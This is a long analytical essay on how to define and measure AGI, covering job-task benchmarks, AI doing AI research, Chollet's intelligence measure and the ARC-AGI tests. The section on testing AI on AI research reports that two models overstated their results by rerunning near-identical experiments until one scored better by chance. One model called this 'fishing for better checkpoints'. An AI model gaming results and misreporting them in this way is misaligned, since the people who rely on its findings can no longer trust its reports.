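Two other tests cover more occupations. One is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a sales spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

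The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval appeared. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. The average project took a person nearly 29 hours and cost over $600. An AI agent gets credit only if its work is good enough for a reasonable client to accept. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

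In the autumn of 2025, the best systems matched professionals about half the time on GDPval but only about 2.5% of the time on the freelance projects. Both results can be right because the tests use different kinds of work. GDPval provides everything the model needs at the start and requires one document, while the freelance projects are longer and often require many files that fit together. They also rely heavily on images and video, which models handled poorly. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the 2.5% doesn't show how they perform in late 2026, but the gap between the tests shows how much the result depends on which work is chosen.

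Tests inside real organisations are more recent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's own research:

| Human time for the task | Agents' success, March 2026 | October 2026 |
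|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These gains are rapid, but performance is well below what METR's tests would suggest. If a leading model can do half of all 12-hour tasks, it ought to do far more than half of the three-hour ones. Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in practice, and that the gap is growing.

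Whether the time horizon is growing depends on how reliable the work has to be. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's own rate. In the same fit, the 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data. But it agrees with Naam, who bases his case on the 80% horizon, and most employers would want a worker who succeeds more than half the time.

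### Why tasks don't add up to a job

Suppose an office manager's week consists of 40 tasks, and a system can do 36 of them, including paying invoices, booking travel and drafting the rota. The system can do 90% of the tasks, but the firm still needs an office manager for the other four, which are calming an angry supplier, noticing that a new employee is struggling, deciding which of two late projects gets the only free meeting room, and working out what the director meant by a vague request.

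The office may need the manager for fewer hours. If the four remaining tasks take up a fifth of the week, one person could in principle run five offices. But the manager may have learned about the angry supplier while paying the invoices. A manager who no longer pays them has to spend time finding out what the system did, which reduces the time saved.

A test of 40 separate tasks leaves out the knowledge a worker builds up on the job, because each task comes with the information needed to do it. METR acknowledges this limitation, comparing its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project and noting that an employee who knows the code would often be faster. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

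An employer also can't assume that running the model again will fix its failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

OpenAI's breakdown shows similar unevenness within one occupation. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users.

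### Testing AI on AI research

AI research is the occupation with the most evidence about whole projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an experiment at Epoch AI. Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO before, and each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

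GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the baseline, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. The 15% figure accounts for how much Sol's method slowed training, which was a lot. A more generous estimate without that correction is 35%. Sol also seems to have achieved its gain by copying older methods from memory.

Both models then overstated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An employer would have to check everything such a researcher handed in, which would remove much of the benefit of hiring one.

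The later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its result, so having ideas wasn't the only difficulty. However, Owen and Bye tested only one invention and stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

A team led from Princeton got a similar result with more open-ended research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them early based on poor data, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so their verdicts may be biased.

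Yet AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November study by METR, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This is compatible with the failures above, because a research group can move twice as fast when agents write code and watch experiments, even if people still choose what to try. The speedup is a large step towards AGI if the definition counts tasks, but it may not be a step at all if the definition requires AI to replace whole jobs.

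### Slow adoption

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than the test scores might suggest. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, only about 39% of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit at all.

One explanation is that the systems can't yet do the work. Wages are most firms' largest cost, so firms ought to be quick to buy a system that could replace a $70,000 employee for $5,000 a year. Use is highest among computing firms, where models also perform best, as one would expect if ability were the limit.

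The alternative is that firms are slow to adopt AI for reasons other than what it can do. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that companies hesitate to hand over control even when the ability is there. Existing contracts, old software and busy managers also slow them down. Electricity is the usual precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories had barely begun to use electric motors two decades after the first central power stations opened, and that the big productivity gains came only in the 1920s, once owners had redesigned their factories around the motors. A survey from 2025 also can't reflect models released in 2026.

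AI companies provide a partial test of whether slow adoption explains the shortfall, because they trust the technology, understand it and have every reason to use it. If delay were the only cause, they would have automated themselves by now. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. Adoption there is very fast, but the company still describes people as central to the research, and its agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Limited ability therefore explains a good part of the shortfall even where the obstacles to adoption are smallest. Delay probably explains much more of it in a hospital or an insurance company.

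The charter's definition requires only that a system *can* outperform people, so low adoption is weak evidence that a system isn't AGI. Transformative AI has to change the economy, so widespread adoption is part of the requirement.

### What scaling trends can establish about paid work

The trend premise is well supported for software. Time horizons have doubled steadily for years, and reanalysis supports the estimated doubling time. But METR plots horizons against release dates rather than compute. Like rising exam scores, the trend therefore supports the compute-plus-algorithms claim much more than the pretraining claim.

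If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach a month of full-time work (167 hours) in mid-2027 and a year (2,000 hours) in late 2028. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An occupation where horizons are a hundred times shorter but double just as fast is only about two and a half years behind.

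This is the best argument that scaling will produce AGI in the economic sense, but it depends on the doubling time being similar across occupations. RL works best when a computer can check the answer, which is common in programming and rare in management. If horizons in management double only every two years, management will keep falling further behind programming. OpenAI's figures suggest that real research work is keeping pace at 50% reliability but perhaps not at 80%. Nobody has published a comparable series for nurses, teachers or sales managers.

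Even a year-long horizon on METR's tasks would not settle the linking premise, because those tasks are self-contained and have a clear measure of success. Repeating the Remote Labor Index or Hong's test on each new generation of models would be more informative, because passing requires work that a client or employer would accept. If the definition includes physical labour, the corresponding trend would have to be measured in robots.

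## AGI as learning new skills as efficiently as a person

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system trained on huge amounts of data for each occupation could count as AGI under an economic definition but not under this one.

The idea comes from the foundation's co-founder François Chollet, who set it out while working at Google. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently the system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. The two go together in people, because a strong chess player must have learned the game using a mind that can learn many other things. But a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers.

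Chollet says developers can increase a program's skill at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and copies the action from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough storage it would play very well, but it would be no better at learning a different game. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

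### The formula

Chollet's measure is generalisation difficulty divided by priors plus experience, averaged over a set of tasks. With the weights included, it looks like this:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ], where the sum runs over curricula C

- The tasks T make up the scope of the comparison. Chollet wants tasks that people can learn and care about, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to cover every environment a computer could simulate.
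- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. Only curricula that bring the system up to θ count, so a system that sometimes fails to learn the task scores lower.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
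- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, divided by the length of the solution.
- GD is generalisation difficulty. Suppose you have the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. GD is the share of the full solution that you would still have to supply.

The "solution" is the shortest program that does the task well enough. Chollet measures all three quantities by program length, using Kolmogorov complexity as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate his measure exactly either.

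Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive term, partly because Chollet describes it as the share of the solution that the training program explains, while his formula gives the share left unexplained. In his small example, a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, for which the right answer is "true". A longer program that keeps both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule for the training examples had also worked for everything that came later, generalisation difficulty would be zero and learning the task would earn no credit.

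Now take two systems that reach the same skill on a task, one after ten examples and the other after a million. The numbers are invented. The solution is 1,000 bits long, both systems start with 200 of those bits, and GD is 0.4 for both. Each of the quick learner's ten examples contains 80 bits that it needs, and it absorbs them all:

0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4

The slow learner absorbs only a sliver of each example, so the next example offers it much the same information again, and Chollet's formula counts that information every time. If each of the million examples offers 40 relevant bits on average, E is 40 million divided by 1,000:

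0.4 / (0.2 + 40,000) = 0.00001

A breadth definition ranks the two systems equally, but Chollet's measure puts the quick learner ahead by a factor of 40,000. The real gap would probably be wider, because a system trained on a million examples has less of the task left to generalise to, which lowers its generalisation difficulty (GD).

The slow learner's developers can't give it a high score by counting experience only from after the million examples. They could then count everything it had already learned as a prior, and P can't exceed 1. But the system would already contain the solution, so GD, and therefore the score, would be close to zero.

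E, a system's experience of a task, measures the relevant information the system has received, not the number of examples. If a system learns all it needs from the first ten of a million repetitive examples, the rest add nothing to E. So the number of tokens in a model's training text doesn't measure its experience of a particular puzzle, since most of the text may have no bearing on that puzzle.

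Chollet doesn't present this as the one true definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. The other asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means. Chollet's formula covers only information, but he lists computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions.

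### What happens to benchmark trends

On this definition, a higher score that comes from more training data isn't in itself evidence of progress toward AGI. The extra data raises the skill, but it also raises P or E, and it may lower GD. Most of the trends that support the scaling argument under other definitions therefore don't support it under this one. Exam scores, capability indices and METR's time horizons all measure what models can do, not how much relevant data they needed to learn it. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, but that is a saving in compute, which a model can achieve without learning from fewer examples.

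Two kinds of trend would still count as evidence. Successive models could need less data to reach a fixed level of skill, or they could score higher on tests that limit the number of examples and use tasks nobody could prepare for.

### The ARC tests

Chollet built a test of the latter kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or sliding a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker sees one more starting grid and must produce its matching grid, with every cell correct. Every puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles are private. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, and the two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

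Larger models made little progress on the test for five years. In a 2020 contest, a program that searched by brute force through combinations of handwritten operations solved about 20% of the private puzzles, while GPT-3 solved none. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle, and at least two members of the public solved each one.

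| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | – |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about 10% | 0% |
| o3 as released, medium setting | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

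The early scores and the preview results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The GPT-4.5 scores come from The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, and the Claude Opus 5 scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize verified the result for Claude Opus 4.5.

Small teams have caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in results released on 4 December. The best team scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The four teams' systems are open source and can run without an internet connection.

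Results up to GPT-4.5 count heavily against the claim that larger pretraining runs are enough. As the models grew over five years, their scores rose from 0% to about 10% on puzzles that most adults find easy. Missing knowledge can't explain the low scores, because the puzzles require hardly any.

### Whether o3 was a new method or more scaling

Results changed abruptly with the o3 preview, a reasoning model that attempted every puzzle several times. It then gave its most common answer, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* A later estimate put the cost per puzzle at $26 with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. The foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

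Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and credited the method. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and fetches the one that fits the prompt, so it fails when a puzzle needs a program it hasn't stored. OpenAI hadn't said how o3 works, but Chollet guessed that it searches through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by some kind of evaluator, until it has assembled a new program for the puzzle. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Mitchell quotes, thought the talk of search was misguided, because o3 could just be one language model producing text in the usual way.

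o3's results can also be read as evidence of a new kind of scaling. More test-time compute did raise its score, and *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists Chollet among its contributors, calls test-time reasoning a second scaling paradigm. But the gain was modest for the amount of compute added. Using 172 times the compute raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, which cut its failures roughly in half. The jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% was far larger, and it came with a new training method.

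Davidson's way of estimating efficiency gains suggests testing whether the old methods would have matched o3's result with enough compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) notes that typical systems with a single chain of reasoning clustered around a ceiling of 30% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests they would not. Two other results make o3 look like less of a sudden jump. The best competition entries of 2024 reached about 55% with ordinary language models, by retraining them on each puzzle's examples or sampling large numbers of candidate answers. ARC Prize also found that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was only about as accurate on the public puzzles as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took ten times as long.

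An ingredient was missing, but several groups found versions of it within about a year. The history of the ARC tests counts against the pretraining claim. It fits the claim that compute plus ordinary algorithmic improvement is enough, if reasoning models count as ordinary improvement. The all-compute claim fails on ARC if "today's methods" means the methods of 2023, but it has done much better if the phrase means the methods of early 2025, which included those used for o3.

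Part of the disagreement is about what efficiency means. Mitchell was disappointed that o3 needed so much computation, because she thinks an intelligent system should use little on a new task. Chollet's formula doesn't penalise computation, because studying three examples for an hour counts as no more experience than studying them for a second. Yet when ARC Prize tested o1 in 2024, it called efficiency critical to the definition of AGI and wanted systems compared on both score and compute. By that stricter standard, o3's 87.5% in December 2024 was a poor result, but it would be much harder to say that of the offline systems that won two years later.

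### How much the models had seen before

The preview's score should also be discounted because OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. The version of o3 released in April 2025 had no direct training on them and scored at most 53% in the runs that ARC Prize could count. But it was also a different model with less compute available, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the lack of direct training.

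In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) think the problem has since grown. ARC's files encode colours as digits. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning contained "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could do much more than train a model on the public puzzles. The model could invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles would be similar to ones it had practised.

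The colour code is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data. It is much weaker evidence that the model had practised on millions of invented puzzles, because the public puzzles and much discussion of them have been on the internet since 2019. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped. They don't attribute the scores to memorisation alone, because they accept that reasoning models can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from what the models already know.

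Very small models provide firmer evidence that practice can produce a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla. Its developers trained it from scratch on only ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The 76% is for the public puzzles, on which the o3 preview had also scored higher than on the hidden ones. Even so, the network came close to the score that astonished people in 2024, although it can't read a sentence.

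This result casts doubt on the linking premise. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called the idea highly speculative and acknowledged that nobody had established the test's validity. Cognizant's network is not quite a human-level solver, but it is close enough to show that a system can score well on ARC without that wider ability.

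An earlier entry, CompressARC, scores far lower than Cognizant's but is more interesting from Chollet's point of view because it has no training before the test. It has only 76,000 parameters, which it sets to random values at the start of each puzzle, and it learns from that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

The denominator of Chollet's formula has two terms, prior knowledge and experience. The tests limit experience by giving every test-taker the same few examples, but they don't limit what a system knew beforehand. Chollet saw this problem in 2019 and wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it, a rule that language models have always broken.

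As a result, low scores on the ARC tests are stronger evidence than high ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a system that learns as efficiently as a person has a 95% chance of doing well, and a heavily prepared system that learns inefficiently has a 70% chance. A good result then multiplies the odds that the system is an efficient learner by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. A bad result multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. GPT-4.5's 10% is therefore fairly strong evidence that it learns less efficiently than a person. Claude Opus 5's 97.5% is much weaker evidence that it learns efficiently, because heavy preparation could also have produced it.

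### The price of being human

If developers must account for everything their model knew beforehand, the same standard should apply to people. An adult who solves an ARC puzzle in 30 seconds has spent decades looking at shapes, and has a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps people seem to learn from three examples only because we don't count that experience and evolution.

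Chollet's reply relies on core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology. It holds that people are born with four sets of assumptions:

- Objects hold together, go on existing when out of sight, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some things are agents, which pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

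The puzzles are meant to require only these assumptions. They contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things, so that schooling gives no advantage and developers can build the same assumptions into a machine. Chollet adds that evolution passes on information very slowly, so the genome can encode only what stays true for ages and matters for survival, and we share most of that innate knowledge with other primates. We may have evolved to expect objects to persist, but we can't have evolved specifically to solve grid puzzles.

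This answers the part of the objection about evolution fairly well, but it is less effective on the part about childhood. Most adults have done jigsaws, played board games and continued patterns in school workbooks, which all looks like relevant experience. Chollet and colleagues say children typically have the required concepts before the age of four. If so, children too young for workbooks should be able to solve at least the easier puzzles, and studying them would be a better test than studying adults. Chollet concedes that psychologists haven't settled the list of innate assumptions and that ARC may not capture it correctly. He also thinks it is generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge, so he recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. That rules out comparing a person with a pretrained language model, which is the comparison people most want to make.

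Chollet counts inherited knowledge against a system's score but not inherited ways of learning, because those "*are* intelligence", which is what he wants to measure. That seems right for a brain. But pretraining may give a language model more than facts. It may teach the model how to work out a rule from a few examples, and by the same reasoning that ability should not count against it. A high score after heavy pretraining would then be a sign of intelligence, even though it took a lot of training to produce. Chollet admits that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective, and how we judge today's models depends on where we draw it.

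Testing the same concepts in another form could help show whether a model has learned how to learn or has only practised grid puzzles, since a model that has only practised should do much worse on the new form. Mitchell called for tests of this sort in 2024. ARC-AGI-3 is partly such a test because it replaces the grid puzzles with unfamiliar games. The leading models scored below 1% on it in March 2026, and ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

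## What the ARC-AGI-3 results show about scaling

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 new video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown at the top left of the screen.

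The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each has at least six levels. The first is easy and mostly teaches the controls, while later ones combine what the player has learned so far. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the developers kept the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

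Only 25 of the games are public, and ARC Prize made them easier than the rest. It tests commercial models on 55 private games and keeps another 55 for a competition. The private games mostly work differently from the public ones, so they should be harder to prepare for than the grid puzzles.

### Scoring by moves

For each level that a system completes, it scores:

(human moves / system's moves)²

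Only moves that affect the game count, so a system can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score. Squaring the ratio of human moves to system moves heavily penalizes wasted moves. A system that took ten times as many moves as the human baseline would score 1% for the level. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number, when it could score at most 4%.

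Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as the baseline on each scores (1/2)² = 25% on every level, and therefore 25% on the game. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, although it got less far. A middling score can therefore mean that a system finished whole games inefficiently or finished only parts of them efficiently.

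A system that beats the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, which can make up for a slow level in the same game. A system can therefore score 100% while being slower than the baseline on a few levels, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level.

### Who the humans were

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten members of the public finished each game on their first attempt. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. ARC Prize's figures for the public games, which are the easier ones, add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored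 48% on the public set.

The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. The baseline excludes players who got stuck earlier, so on hard levels it reflects the stronger players. On the last level of the game bp35, it is based on only two players.

In another respect the baseline is probably too easy to beat. Testers got $5 for each game they finished but nothing extra for saving moves, and they had no paper to write on. They likely often pressed a key to see what it did because that was quicker than working it out. A model loses nothing by thinking for a long time before it presses a key. People with a notepad, more time and a reason to save moves would probably have used fewer.

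### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch scored 0.5%. By November several models were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* gives most of these figures, which are for the private games:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | – | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
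| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | September | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept between moves | September | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't state which set-up produced the October and November scores. It lists the higher of GPT-6's two figures, so the later scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

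Models that did well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 didn't necessarily do well on the games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the puzzles but scored 7.8% on the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. One possible explanation is that developers had prepared their models for the puzzles, as ARC Prize suspected. Another is that the games, unlike the puzzles, require exploration and memory.

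*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's study of 160 replays from the spring, supports the second explanation to some extent. ARC Prize found that the models often noticed what a key did without working out how the game functioned. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and saw by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never put the two together. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout. In a third game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept the theory, and got stuck on the second level.

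GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept between moves, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could finish the games, and Astra's results refuted that.

Astra also invented a shorthand as it played and used it to write down how the games worked. In one game, its notes gave the length of each moving part, the coordinates of the control that changed it, and the order of the changes. In another, they recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Claude Opus 5 had already put games into algebraic notation in July, as The Decoder reported, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and more compact.

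In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving guards. Another program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this test is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people. But Astra did build an explicit model of a game's rules and check it against the game, which the spring models had failed to do even in simple cases.

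### How much the software around the model matters

Astra's two scores differ because the tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately basic. It gives every model the same short prompt and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward.

OpenAI investigated this harness in July because it couldn't explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but score 7.8% on simple games. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and its brief comments about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

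The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens, while a single late level can take a person 50 moves.

OpenAI then reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

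ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of custom harnesses, because the researchers who build this software can put their own understanding of the games into it. The score then measures their intelligence as well as the model's. In early testing, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0% on another.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". When Astra was released in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published both results.

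Many people then compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentions the changed settings in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that on the same harness Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Sol's score with the newer settings is only an estimate of around 30%, from an OpenAI note quoted by intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. On either comparison, Astra is far ahead of Sol, which came out two months earlier.

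Other harnesses produced even larger differences. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports about 96% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Sol's score on those games ranges from 13% to about 96%, depending on the software around it. The 96% is a company's own result on games that its engineers could study in advance, so it warrants a lot of skepticism. Still, Sol can probably learn unfamiliar games, despite the 13% score.

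### Which harness fits the definition

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also puts every company's models on equal terms.

But the human players didn't play under those conditions. Most people would do badly if, after each move, they forgot all their reasoning except what they had written down, and also forgot everything that happened more than about 40 moves ago. ARC Prize's definition of AGI compares a system's learning with a person's, so the fairer test lets the system keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The settings that allow this also contain no information about the games, so Chollet's objection to custom harnesses doesn't apply to them.

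The standard harness measures more narrowly how well a model can pick out and write down what it will need later. This skill is useful on long projects, where no record can hold everything. Someone who requires AGI to manage with only its own notes can reasonably prefer the 62.7% score. Even that score isn't clearly below human level, because the average tester scored an estimated 48% on easier games.

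Neither harness tests whether the learning lasts. The median human attempt took 7.4 minutes, and nobody checked whether Astra could still play a game a week after learning it. If a skill disappears when the session ends, the system arguably hasn't acquired it, so the problem of continual learning arises again.

### What the rise owes to scale

Scores rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, but this does not by itself establish the trend premise of the scaling argument, which requires scores to rise *with scale*. The scores come from a series of products that differ in many ways at once. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls Astra the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre programme, and also "lightly looped", which means it passes its data through some of the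 same layers more than once. If both descriptions are right, OpenAI changed the amount of compute and the architecture at the same time.

The only comparison that comes close to a controlled experiment concerns test-time compute. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which set how much it thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
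|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, Astra's score rises steadily from low effort to max, although for unclear reasons it scores higher with no reasoning than at low effort. The run at max effort cost about $26,000, compared with about $48,000 at medium, because Astra needed fewer moves at max.

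In the other harness, effort makes almost no difference. This is partly because scores can't go above 100%, but it also suggests that longer thinking doesn't explain Astra's lead over its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning kept and its effort set to max, while Astra scored 96.7% on the harder private games with its effort set to none. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from how OpenAI built and trained the model.

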